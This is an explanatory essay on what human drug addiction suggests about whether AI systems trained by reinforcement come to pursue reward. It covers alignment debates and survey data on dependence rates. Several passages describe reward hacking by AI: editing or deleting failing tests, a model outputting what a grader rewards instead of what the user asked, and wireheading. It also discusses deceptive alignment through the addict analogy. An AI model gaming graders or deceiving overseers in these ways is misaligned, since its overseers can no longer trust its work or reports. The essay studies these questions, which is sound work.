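# What drug addiction in people suggests about reward-seeking in trained AI systems

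## What do drugs and AI training have in common?

Drug addiction and one common method of training AI systems both involve reinforcement, in which the consequence of an action makes that action more likely to happen again. Psychologists call such a consequence a reinforcer. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry rat, heroin can be one for a person, and a high score can be one for a computer program in training. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have therefore looked to human drug use for evidence about whether a system trained with reward ends up pursuing the reward.

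### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries an action, a grader (a program, model or person) gives the result a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that highly rated actions become more frequent. The system's rule for choosing actions in each situation is called its policy.

Suppose a language model has to repair a program that fails its tests, and it has two ways of going about it: rewriting a whole function or patching a single line. At the start each has a 50% chance. The model rewrites the function, the tests pass, and the grader assigns a score of 1, where recent attempts have averaged 0.5. One standard algorithm keeps a preference number for each action and makes the chance of each action proportional to *e* raised to its preference. After an attempt, the preference for the action taken changes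 by

step size × (score − average score) × (1 − chance of that action),

and the preference for the other action moves the opposite way, by the step size times the same difference in scores times that other action's own chance. With a step size of 1, one preference rises by 0.25 and the other falls by 0.25. The chance of rewriting the function next time goes from 50% to about 62%. Had the attempt scored 0.5, exactly the average, nothing would have changed. Developers apply the same principle to networks with billions of adjustable numbers, where an adjustment after one task also alters behaviour on similar tasks.

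Training cannot directly reinforce an action that the system never tries, because that action earns no score. The system therefore needs to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The score is used only to calculate how to adjust the system. The training rule does not require the system to have any notion of a score, or to take one into account when it acts.

### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and wireheading

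Reward can shape a system thoroughly without becoming its goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. This habit went along with reward in training, but the agent was seeking neither the coin nor the score.

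Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to score points by circling endlessly and crashing into targets, and never finished the race. In the programming example above, a model that could edit the tests might score 1 by deleting the ones that fail. The algorithm would then make deletion more likely, just as it made genuine repairs more likely, even if the model never thought about reward.

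Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or some other form of oversight, and its beliefs about that process guide its behaviour. In one example they picked by hand from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4. The definition covers systems that treat the grader's approval as an end in itself and systems that pursue it as a means, for instance to avoid modification or to gain influence later. It also allows for degrees, and for a model that reasons about graders in programming tasks but never in ordinary chat.

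*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the same researchers, points out that hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model might, out of narrow habit, mark every difficult test to be skipped. Another might reason constantly about its grader, conclude that it rewards honest work, and therefore work honestly.

A test from the alignment debate helps distinguish a system that reward has shaped from one that pursues reward. The system must choose between doing the task without reward and getting the reward without doing the task. In the programming example, it can either fix the program and get no score, or leave the program broken and get a score of 1. A system that reliably takes the score is optimising for reward, while one that reliably fixes the program is not, however much reward was used to train it. Ordinary training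 rarely poses this choice, because fixing the program also earns the score, so good scores alone cannot show which kind of system the training has produced. The test differs slightly from the definition in terms of beliefs because it looks only at behaviour. A system that wants approval as a means to something else might take the score only while doing so serves that end.

Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal, or of whatever measures it, instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through electrodes, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) shows why people worry about it, with a short proof that wireheading can earn an agent more reward than honest work. Suppose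 the reward the agent observes at each step runs from 0 to 1. Wireheading always produces an observed reward of 1, while no honest action yields more than some lower figure *r* on average. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. An agent that wireheads forever collects 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ) on average. The difference is at least 1 − *r*, which is positive because *r* is below 1. If γ is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, the wireheading agent collects 10 and the other collects at most 9.8.

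The proof applies to an agent that already maximises the reward it observes and can take the wireheading action. It does not show whether training produces such an agent, or whether a system that has never taken the action would start to take it. Drug use looks like evidence on both questions.

### Why drugs invite the comparison

Brains learn in part from a signal that something went better than expected. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) illustrates this with a soda machine. If you put in your money and two sodas come out, you will be more willing to use that machine again. If nothing comes out, you will be less willing. If the one soda you paid for comes out, your willingness doesn't change, although you still enjoy the drink. In the programming example, "score minus average score" is the same kind of signal. Cells that release dopamine, one of the brain's chemical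 messengers, appear to carry such a signal.

Drugs can act on such systems directly. Redish writes that every drug people or animals reliably take voluntarily acts like some chemical the brain itself uses. Heroin and morphine activate a receptor for the body's own opioids. Cocaine blocks the reabsorption of dopamine, so more stays between the cells, and nicotine acts on the receptors for acetylcholine. A drug can thus trigger part of the brain's response to success when the person has done nothing but take the drug. Taking a drug is therefore close to the wireheading action in the proof, and billions of people have had the chance to do it.

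Reinforcement is still different from pleasure. In early studies with electrodes in human brains, the stimulation people repeated most was not always the kind they rated most pleasant. So a person who keeps taking a drug may not be taking it for the feeling, and repetition alone is weak evidence of what any person or system is aiming at.

### What dependence means

A person can use heroin without being dependent on it. Dependence is a diagnosis that a clinician or interviewer reaches by counting symptoms. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, which appeared in 1994, required at least three of seven within the same 12 months. As *Diagnosing Co-Morbid Drug Use in Patients With Alcohol Use Disorders* sets them out, two of the seven are physiological: tolerance, the need for more of the drug to get the same effect, and withdrawal, the illness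 that follows when a person stops. The other five concern loss of control and its consequences:

- taking more than intended, or for longer
- wanting or trying to cut down, without success
- spending a great deal of time on getting the drug, using it or recovering from it
- giving up important activities because of it
- carrying on despite a physical or psychological problem that the drug has probably caused or made worse

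Tolerance and withdrawal on their own are weak evidence of addiction. *What's in a Word?*, an article in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, explains that animals begin to adapt to opiates after a single dose, and that stopping abruptly after several days causes withdrawal. Some antidepressants and heart medicines have similar effects. The article describes addiction as a loss of control over intense urges to take a drug, even at the cost of serious harm. Much of the confusion between these effects and addiction dates from the 1980s, when the committee revising psychiatry's diagnostic manual chose "dependence" over "addiction" as the name of the disorder by one vote. Supporters of "dependence" thought "addiction" would stigmatise patients. The article, co-written by a member of that committee, calls the decision a serious mistake because doctors who saw tolerance and withdrawal then assumed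 addiction and left patients in pain.

The fifth edition, DSM-5, dropped the label in 2013 and merged dependence with a separate diagnosis called abuse. For opioids, the merged diagnosis is opioid use disorder. *Opioid Use Disorder*, a page for clinicians from the CDC, the US public health agency, lists 11 criteria, including craving. Meeting two or three within a year makes a case mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. The tolerance and withdrawal criteria do not count for patients who take opioids solely under appropriate medical supervision.

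A mild substance use disorder has a lower diagnostic threshold than dependence did in the older DSM-IV. *Genetics of substance use disorders* cites a comparison in which a threshold of four of the 11 criteria best matched DSM-IV dependence for alcohol, cocaine and opioids. Rates of opioid use disorder that include mild cases therefore tend to be higher than rates of dependence in the same group. In everyday speech, "addiction" can mean almost any of these conditions, though specialists often reserve the word for severe cases.

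People also stop meeting the criteria, with or without treatment. DSM-5 calls this early remission after three months and sustained remission after twelve, even if craving persists. According to *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders*, an account of the revision, many clinical studies use drug use itself as the measure instead. A man who once depended on heroin and now takes it twice a year without trouble could be in remission under DSM-5 but count as relapsed in those studies.

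### How epidemiologists estimate the risk

Researchers could in principle measure how often a drug leads to dependence by giving it to a random half of a large group and following everybody. They aren't allowed to do that to people, so epidemiologists study people who were exposed to the drug anyway. Some follow a cohort, which is a defined group such as every patient who received an opioid at certain hospitals in a certain year. Others use a survey, which questions a sample of the population, often only once, and depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. Surveys also can't include people who have died, and they may leave out other groups. NESARC, a large US survey of alcohol and drug use, interviewed 34,653 people in 2004–2005, all of them civilians living outside institutions, so it left out prisoners and serving soldiers.

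The rate of addiction then varies greatly with the denominator, the group in which cases are counted. If 100 out of 1,000 people try a drug and 15 of them become dependent on it, the rate is 1.5% of the population and 15% of those who tried the drug. If 30 people used it every week and they included all 15 cases, the rate is also 50% of weekly users. The 15% figure, dependence among users, comes nearest to what most people mean when they ask how addictive a drug is.

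Real figures vary just as much. With the threshold at two criteria, *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* reports an alcohol use disorder in 11% of past-year drinkers in a national US survey, 21% of drinkers in emergency departments in several countries, and 49% of drinkers in a clinical sample from one metropolitan area. The clinical figure is high because clinics see people whose drinking has caused problems. Raising the threshold to three criteria cuts the national figure to 6%, with no change in anyone's drinking. Survey design matters too. *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders* describes a US survey that asks about the 11 criteria only if people used the substance on six or more days in the past year, so someone who tried cannabis twice isn't asked about them.

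Even with the right denominator, selection into exposure remains a problem. People who choose to try heroin differ from people who do not, perhaps in age, friends, earlier troubles or appetite for risk, and some of these differences may themselves raise the risk of dependence. If 15% of those who tried a drug became dependent, the rate might not have been the same among those who turned it down, had they tried it. The most useful cases are those in which exposure depended more on circumstance and less on choice, as when an army sends young men to a country full of cheap heroin or a surgeon prescribes an opioid after an operation. Such cases also help identify moderators, which are factors like price, company or the other rewards in a person's life that change how strongly exposure leads to dependence.

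Such rates are the closest thing there is to a measurement of what happens when a learner that already cares about other things can get a very strong reinforcer. If reward partly shapes people, what does their response to such reinforcers show about AI systems trained by reward?

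## What have alignment writers concluded from human drug use?

Writers on AI alignment have drawn opposite conclusions from human drug use. Some point out that most people never organise their lives around the strongest reinforcers available to them, and infer that reward can shape a learner without becoming its goal. Others focus on the people who do, and take them as an example of how an AI system could pursue one thing regardless of the consequences.

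### Turner's argument

Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward need not become a trained system's goal, because reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it but doesn't supply the thought of reward. One of his examples is going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that your friends are good company and that the shop is close. If you had gone because you expected the pizza to be rewarding, learning would have strengthened that thought instead, and enough such meals might turn you into someone who acts for the sake of reward.

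Turner's AI example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training builds up habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour, Turner doubts that it would want to seize the button. Its decisions come from habits concerned with rubbish, and pressing the button would only make it press the button more.

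Turner argues that training need not favour systems that want to score well, because selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. In the coin game described earlier, for example, training favoured running to the right as much as pursuing the score. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible.

Drugs come in as a test of the idea that a learner trained by reward is bound to end up maximising it:

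1. People learn partly by reward.
2. If such learning guaranteed a reward-maximising policy, it would drive people to the most rewarding drugs, wherever in the world those were.
3. It doesn't drive most people there.
4. So learning by reward carries no such guarantee under realistic conditions, and AI developers shouldn't assume one.

This is a modest conclusion. It leaves open that a particular system might come to pursue reward for some particular reason.

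### The cocaine example in numbers

The theorems behind the supposed guarantee cover methods such as value iteration, which keeps a table of the value of every situation. In each round, it updates each entry to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next situation. Turner imagines cocaine on the far side of the world. Suppose taking it once yields a reward of 100, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and staying at home yields 1 per step forever.

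In the first round, the place with the cocaine gets a value of 100. In the next round, the place one step away gets 90, then the one before it gets 81, and so on back towards home. From twenty steps away, the trip is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12.2. Staying at home is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The policy is therefore to go to the cocaine, even if there is no reward on the way or afterwards.

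From twenty-two steps away the trip is worth only about 9.8, so the policy is to stay at home. Even a perfect reward-maximiser, then, would not always travel to a drug. Whether it does depends on the size of the reward, the distance and how heavily it discounts the future. If it could take the drug again at every later step, the destination would be worth 1,000, and the trip would be worthwhile from as far as 43 steps away.

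Value iteration starts with every reward in its table, but many learners have to find rewards by trying actions. If such a learner starts with a value of zero for the drug and never tries it, that value stays at zero and the learner chooses home at any distance. Convergence theorems for these learners assume that they keep trying every action. Turner points out that an agent that tried everything even once would soon die. In the comments on Turner's essay, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives the example of dropping an anvil on your own head.

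But people can learn about a drug without taking it. Someone who has only read about heroin may believe it would be extremely rewarding. Lack of exploration explains why heroin has not reinforced that person's behaviour, but not why they turn it down.

### Why people decline drugs they know about

Turner thinks people's existing values keep them away from addictive drugs. A woman who loves her dog can foresee that heavy drug use would make her care less about it, so she avoids the drug. Similarly, a robot whose goal is to put rubbish away could foresee that pressing its reward button would change its goal to getting the button pressed. Almost any goal other than reward gives an agent a reason not to press it. Turner would still keep the button out of reach until the system can predict the effects of pressing it, just as he would keep cocaine away from a baby.

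Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the essay, challenged this reasoning. Turner had described an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 each, and knows of a maze with a blueberry worth 100. It foresees that eating the blueberry would make it chase blueberries, so it stays out of the maze. Cannell replied that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can presumably also predict the reward, and that if it plans by predicted reward, it would go and get the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an existing planning algorithm, would too. Turner answered that people noticed that indulging a vice leads to more of it long before they knew that brains had reward circuits. He wasn't sure when such caution would prevail.

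The dispute is about what an agent uses to judge its plans. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes explains that many planning systems use a value function, an estimate of how good a plan is, learned from experience, rather than the reward itself. Training moves the estimate towards the actual reward, but it can be far off for things the system has never done. When somebody refuses an addictive drug, they are acting on a value function that rates taking it as bad, even though the reward for taking it would be high. Some people also change their own rewards. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

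Turner thinks this pattern is a reason to worry less about wireheading. Byrnes thinks it also poses a problem for programmers, because a system that keeps its reward from changing its current values will do so even if those values are wrong.

### Turner's concessions

Turner accepts that some people value reward strongly and many value it weakly, and he calls this the strongest remaining evidence for the view he opposes. He also suspects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. A reward-seeker would make a similar choice in the test described earlier, although pleasure and reinforcement are different things. He predicts that reward will usually be a secondary motive.

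In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly from scores, as in the programming example, without a separate model that predicts what each action will lead to.

In 2025 Turner gave up one of his replies to critics, who had asked why a policy would not think about reward early in training and then have that thought reinforced. He had answered in 2022 that one might as well ask why a robot working in a blue room would not come to pursue blue walls. But a language model reads a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about reward, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can reinforce. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce systems that reliably choose reward over the task.

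This weakens the comparison with people as well. Children become attached to friends and interests years before they hear that brains have a reward system, whereas a language model may know about reward before training has given it any firm attachments.

### Selection, brains and the people who do get addicted

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, made the main case against Turner in the comments on the essay. He argued that what gets rewarded is almost never exactly the same as the intended task. Suppose a grader rewards repairing a program properly in 95% of tasks and something else in the other 5%. A policy that always repairs the program averages 0.95, while one that predicts what the grader will reward and does it averages 1. Because training favors the higher score, Christiano expects it to tend to select policies that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded, once a system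 understands its situation well enough.

Byrnes replied that other features of training could outweigh a small advantage in score, and that an agent might deliberately avoid situations where pursuing reward would mean departing from the task, just as he avoids addictive drugs. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found such avoidance plausible if those situations are rare and dramatic, such as a chance to seize control of the reward, but less plausible if paying attention to the grader helps a little on almost every task. This is a serious problem for the drug comparison, because a system in training cannot avoid its grader the way a person can avoid heroin.

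Aims other than reward on the current task could also do well under such selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats reward-seeking as just one of several motives closely tied to success in training.

Christiano also doubted that people are good evidence. Human brains evolved with much more than a capacity to learn from reward, and he found it hard to explain the fear of death, or the wish to see one's children succeed, as products of reward alone. If people resist drugs because of inborn drives like these, their resistance is weak evidence about a system that lacks those drives. Byrnes thinks reward has an outsized influence on human goals, though he agrees that it isn't the only influence. Counting who takes drugs can't settle this disagreement, because a refusal looks the same whether the motive is learned or inborn.

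Others pointed to the people whom Turner's argument treats as exceptions. One commenter noted that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs, and that some become addicts while others use moderately for years. Matthew Gray, who comments as Vaniver, was alarmed that heroin addiction happens at all, whereas he thought Turner was reassured that it happens only sometimes. Many people avoid heroin because others have warned them, and Gray doubted that this would work for a superintelligent system. Turner replied, reasonably, that if people vary so much, a designer could probably make the tendency very small, provided the designer understood the causes.

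### Do better planners pursue reward more?

Participants in an online discussion that began in October 2024 debated when, if ever, reward becomes the target of a trained system. One argued that Turner's claim is wrong even for the model-free methods he restricts it to, because a model-free method can produce a policy that tracks reward. In this participant's example, a network chooses between left and right, and left gives a reward of 1. A simple network learns to choose left, and if the rewards are then swapped, it keeps choosing left until further training changes it. A network with a memory, which receives the history of its rewards as input, switches to the right after perhaps five failures, with no further training.

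The second network does follow reward, and the training method didn't need to plan anything. But getting the reward is the whole task in this game, so the example can't show whether the network would take a reward at the expense of a task.

Another participant, whose research had focused on dopamine, tried to explain why people who plan their important decisions sometimes die for others, and why most say they would refuse a machine offering a lifetime of simulated pleasure. The participant suggested that people do aim at reward but estimate it badly. For example, the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid that it outweighs years of expected pleasure. If so, a more capable planner would pursue reward more consistently. A third participant objected that many highly capable people give up pleasure for what they care about, so any link between ability and reward-seeking must be weak.

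### Byrnes on reward buttons

Byrnes has also considered an AI in which nothing competes with the reward. In a 2025 discussion he examined a plan, which he calls terrible, to build an AI whose one strong motive is to have its reward button pressed, so that whoever controls the button can get work out of it. A critic objected that addicts don't behave so simply, because they often wish they could stop wanting the drug, or they look for a better one.

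Byrnes answered that addicts want to stop because they have many other drives, which compete with the drug. The plan would remove those drives from the AI beforehand. He compared the result to clinical depression, in which music, friends and curiosity lose their appeal, except that the button would still appeal to the AI.

As for looking for a better drug, Byrnes accepts that the AI might at first want other red buttons pressed too. But he has in mind a system that keeps learning while it acts, as a brain does. It would press the other buttons, get no reward and soon learn that only the real one works. A system whose training had ended could keep the mistaken preference indefinitely.

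This is consistent with what Byrnes says about people who refuse drugs. On his account, an agent that cares about other things can foresee what the reward would do to it and stay away, but an agent without such concerns that encounters the reward repeatedly ends up wanting it more than anything else.

### Addicts as models of deceptive agents

*Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, by Nadia Mir-Montazeri and Jan Kirchner, uses addiction to illustrate what a misaligned AI might do. Mir-Montazeri had treated addicted patients as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. The essay opens with "Dave", a composite of several patients, who starts using drugs at 14 and later becomes homeless. He repeatedly comes home in tears and asks to sleep on the couch. Each time, his family believes he has changed, and after a few days he disappears with whatever he can carry.

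Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner start from the premise that severe addiction makes a person pursue one goal almost to the exclusion of others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that agents with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of his five intermediate goals in addicts: acquiring resources, improving technology and keeping the final goal unchanged. They do not find that addicts try to become more intelligent. They also concede that addicts probably don't protect their final goal on purpose. Instead, drug culture protects it by separating users from people who might help them stop.

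Depending on other people leads to deception. Dave needs shelter, money and prescriptions from people who would refuse if they knew what he planned, so he benefits from seeming reformed. The paper acknowledges that this falls short of deceptive alignment in the technical sense, in which a system behaves well during training to avoid being modified, until that threat has passed. It also notes that managing other people's beliefs is common throughout human life.

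Alignment writers also look for lessons in addiction treatment. From naltrexone they take the idea of editing the part of a model that represents reward, from methadone the idea of offering a less harmful substitute goal, and from support groups the idea of having AI systems monitor one another. Another of their examples, motivational interviewing, counts against their premise. Patients choose cards naming the values that matter most to them, such as love or honesty, and talk about how these fit with their drug use, which could hardly work if they had only one goal left.

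Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner think the comparison has an important weakness. Addiction tends to impair thinking, which limits the harm an addict can do, but an AI need not be impaired in this way. Their evidence comes from a psychiatric ward, so it can show how some severely addicted people treat those who keep them from a drug, but not how many people who try a drug come to behave this way.

### What each argument assumes about people

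Each of these arguments needs something to be true of people:

- Turner's argument against a guarantee needs most people who could get a strongly rewarding drug not to end up pursuing it. If they simply never try it, they show the effect of limited exploration. Dependence among users is the better test of what happens after exposure.
- The explanation from existing values, which Turner and Byrnes share, needs people to refuse or stop because they foresee harm to things they care about. If price, law or lack of supply does most of the work, the explanation loses much of its support.
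- Christiano's doubt about the human evidence needs inborn drives, or something else besides learning from reward, to account for much of what people want.
- Gray's worry needs some people to become addicted even when they understand the danger. Turner's answer to him needs the differences between people to have causes that someone could identify and change.
- The suggestion that better planners pursue reward more needs foresight to draw people towards drugs at least as often as it keeps them away.
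- Byrnes's reward-button argument needs repeated exposure to be most dangerous for people with few other rewards, and less dangerous for people with many.
- The comparison by Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner needs severe addiction to make people lastingly single-minded, even when their surroundings change. Frequent remission without treatment would count against it.

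## How many people who try a drug become dependent, and who are they?

Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it. In US surveys, the share who do ranges from about 4% for inhalants to about a quarter for heroin, and nicotine is the only drug with a lifetime estimate above half. This fits Turner's claim that learning from reward does not guarantee pursuing it. But a quarter is still a lot of people, and the rate is much higher among those who keep using the drug.

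### Lifetime rates for each drug

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) is a much-cited comparison based on the National Comorbidity Survey, for which interviewers questioned 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54 between 1990 and 1992. The interviewers, who were not clinicians, read out fixed questions, and a computer program checked whether the answers met the definition of dependence at the time, which was three of nine symptoms lasting at least a month or recurring over a longer period. For prescription medicines, a "user" was someone who had taken them outside a doctor's instructions, for example to get high, so patients who took painkillers only as directed are not counted as users.

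| Drug | Ever used | Ever dependent, as a share of everyone | Ever dependent, as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 75.6% | 24.1% | 31.9% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 0.4% | 23.1% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Other stimulants | 15.3% | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Sedatives and tranquillisers | 12.7% | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Painkillers | 9.7% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
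| Psychedelics | 10.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Inhalants | 6.8% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

More people had become dependent on cannabis than on cocaine because nearly three times as many had tried it, although each cannabis user's risk was only about half as high. The heroin estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 12% to 34%, because only 1.5% of the sample, or about 120 people, had tried the drug.

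"Ever dependent" here means dependent at any time up to the day of the interview. A 16-year-old who had started drinking the year before and had not become dependent counted as a drinker without dependence, even though dependence could still develop in the decades ahead.

### How the risk builds up over time

*Probability and Predictors of Transition From First Use to Dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) addressed this problem by applying survival analysis to the NESARC survey. For each year after first use, this method estimates the chance that someone who is not yet dependent becomes dependent that year, then combines these chances into a cumulative risk. If the chance were 2% every year, the cumulative risk would be 2% after one year, about 18% after ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 55% after forty (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), even though the risk in each year stayed the same.

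The ten-year figures below come from a passage of the paper that the reference site Drug Policy Facts reproduces. They are close to those Wagner and Anthony had obtained from the National Comorbidity Survey in *From first drug use to drug dependence* (2002).

| Drug | Users analysed | Dependent within ten years | Dependent within a lifetime | Years until half the cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
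| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 |

After ten years, nicotine and cocaine look almost equally addictive. Smokers' risk of dependence keeps accumulating for decades after that, whereas most cocaine users who become dependent do so within a few years.

The lifetime figure for nicotine, 67.5%, probably also reflects who counted as a user. The 15,918 nicotine users made up 46% of the people NESARC interviewed twice, but 76% of people in the table from Anthony and colleagues had smoked at some time. The NESARC group therefore seems to leave out many people who only ever tried a few cigarettes, which makes its figure closer to a rate for established smokers. The 32% from Anthony and colleagues covers everyone who had ever smoked, but it counts only dependence that had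 developed by the time of the interview.

Nicotine ranks first on both figures, although its high is mild compared with that of cocaine or heroin. The intensity of a drug's pleasure must therefore be a poor guide to how many of its users become dependent. Nicotine has other advantages as a reinforcer, since a person can smoke twenty cigarettes a day, legally and cheaply, without missing work.

People can also become dependent on a drug without enjoying their first dose. *Dopamine D1 Receptor Gene Variation Modulates Opioid Dependence Risk* reports that 256 of 394 people addicted to opioids said their first use had not been comfortable. Only 13% still described the drug that way once they were dependent. The study has no such figures for people who tried opioids and stopped, so it cannot show whether a pleasant first dose raises the risk of dependence.

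### Heroin in the first two years

Surveys agree fairly well on how many people who try heroin, the drug that worried Gray, ever become dependent on it. Martins, Sarvet and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in US Lifetime Heroin Use and Heroin Use Disorder Prevalence*, found that in the 2001–2002 round of NESARC, 28% of people who had ever used heroin had been dependent on it, compared with 25% in a new sample in 2012–2013. Pooling these figures with the 23% from the National Comorbidity Survey gives an estimate of 26%.

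*Risk of heroin dependence in newly incident heroin users* (Santiago Rivera, Havens and colleagues, 2018) covers more than 1,000 people who had started heroin within the previous 12 months, drawn from the yearly National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2002 to 2016. About 30% were already dependent, with a range of 23% to 38%. The rate approached 50% to 60% in some recent years, according to MSUToday's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018). James Anthony, the senior researcher, suggested that heroin might have been cheaper or easier to get in those years. Chance could also explain some of the swings, because the sample averages only about 70 people a year.

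Official figures from the same survey are less than half as high. SAMHSA, the US government agency that runs the survey, used the 2004–2006 rounds to study people who had first taken heroin 13 to 24 months before their interview (SAMHSA, 2008). In the year before the interview, 13.4% had been dependent on heroin, 17.2% had used it without being dependent, and 69.4% had not used it.

Much of the gap comes from timing. If a woman tries heroin in January, is dependent by March and stops for good in October, an interviewer that November records a new user who became dependent. An interviewer in December of the following year asks about the past 12 months and records no heroin use. The 30% includes people whose dependence was brief, while the 13.4% covers only people who had started at least a year before the interview and were dependent during the year leading up to it. The SAMHSA figures also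 predate the years with the highest rates, and by the second year more of the people with the worst problems may have died or gone to prison.

Losses of this kind may also explain why the lifetime estimate (26%) is lower than the first-year estimate (30%), even though a group's lifetime rate cannot be lower than its first-year rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people who try heroin become dependent. By the time of the survey, a third of those 300 and 5% of the other 700 are dead or in prison. The interviewers will find 200 cases among 865 people, or 23%. A short window loses fewer people, which is one of Anthony's reasons for preferring it. It still misses anyone who dies from the first dose, as he told Live Science for *One-Third of New Heroin Users Become Dependent on It*.

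### Trying a drug and using it regularly

Many people who try heroin hardly use it again. Anthony told Live Science that about half never want to repeat the experience. If so, a dependence rate of 30% among everyone who tries heroin amounts to 60% among those who might continue.

In the SAMHSA figures, of every 1,000 people who had started heroin one to two years earlier, 694 had not used it in the past year, 172 had used it without dependence and 134 were dependent. The dependence rate was therefore 13% among everyone who had tried heroin, but 44% among the 306 who had used it in the past year. The rate among past-year users is higher still when long-term users are included. *Vital Signs*, a report on US heroin trends, put past-year use in 2011–2013 at 2.6 per 1,000 people and past-year heroin abuse or dependence at 1.9 per 1,000, which means that roughly 73% of past-year users had a disorder.

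Cougle, Hakes and colleagues (2016), in *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users*, made the comparison for other drugs using data from the first round of NESARC. The percentages are the share of each group that was dependent in the past year.

| Drug | Any use in the past year | Weekly use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 46.1% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Cocaine | 23.9% | 49.9% | not given |
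| Cannabis | 8.0% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| Alcohol | 5.8% | 11.0% | 15.1% |

For cannabis and cocaine, the rate of dependence is twice as high among weekly users as among all users, although the cocaine figure comes from only 58 weekly users. For nicotine, the two rates are nearly the same, because 80% of past-year smokers smoked every day. Three years later, a total of 67% of the weekly smokers had become dependent, almost the same as the lifetime estimate from Lopez-Quintero and colleagues.

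Byrnes's argument about reward buttons concerns an agent that gets the reward repeatedly, so weekly users are a closer match for that agent than people who tried a drug once. But dependence makes people use more, so any group of frequent users will include many dependent people. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that weekly use causes dependence in half of cocaine users. Many frequent users are also not dependent, including about 85% of daily drinkers.

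### Memory, honesty and the choice of diagnosis

Forgetting may lower lifetime estimates considerably. Cougle and colleagues cite research in which repeated interviews over the years identified about twice as many people with psychiatric disorders, including alcohol and cannabis dependence, as asking people once about their whole lives. Anthony and colleagues found that about 10% of drinkers aged 45 to 54 reported symptoms that amounted to dependence at some time in their lives, compared with about 16% in each of the younger age groups. The older drinkers had had more years to become dependent, so some had probably forgotten their symptoms, or the worst affected had died. Their generation may also have drunk differently.

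People may also hide their drug use or symptoms. Anthony and Echeagaray-Wagner (2000), in *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use*, note that people generally report less drinking and smoking than sales and tax records imply. Concealment could make the estimated rate of dependence among users too low or too high. It lowers the rate when people admit using heroin but hide their symptoms, and raises it when users without symptoms deny ever having used it.

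The choice of diagnosis can matter more than either. For 2001–2002, Martins and colleagues found dependence in 28% of people who had ever used heroin, or 63% when they also counted the milder diagnosis of abuse. By 2012–2013 the combined figure had fallen to 43%, almost entirely because fewer users met the criteria for abuse. For cannabis, *Challenging the “Inoffensiveness” of Regular Cannabis Use*, a study of young Swiss men, cites a rate of one user in six or seven for Australia, New Zealand and the United States, well above the 9% in both large US surveys.

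The heroin data in these studies end in 2016. Since then fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, has displaced much of the heroin sold in the United States. The number of Americans trying heroin for the first time fell from 170,000 in 2016 to 81,000 in 2017, according to the DEA's *New Report* (2018). The 30% figure may not apply to people who start on fentanyl. A stronger drug may cause dependence more often, but it also kills more people before they can be surveyed, and some users do not know which drug they have taken.

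### Who starts and who goes on to have problems
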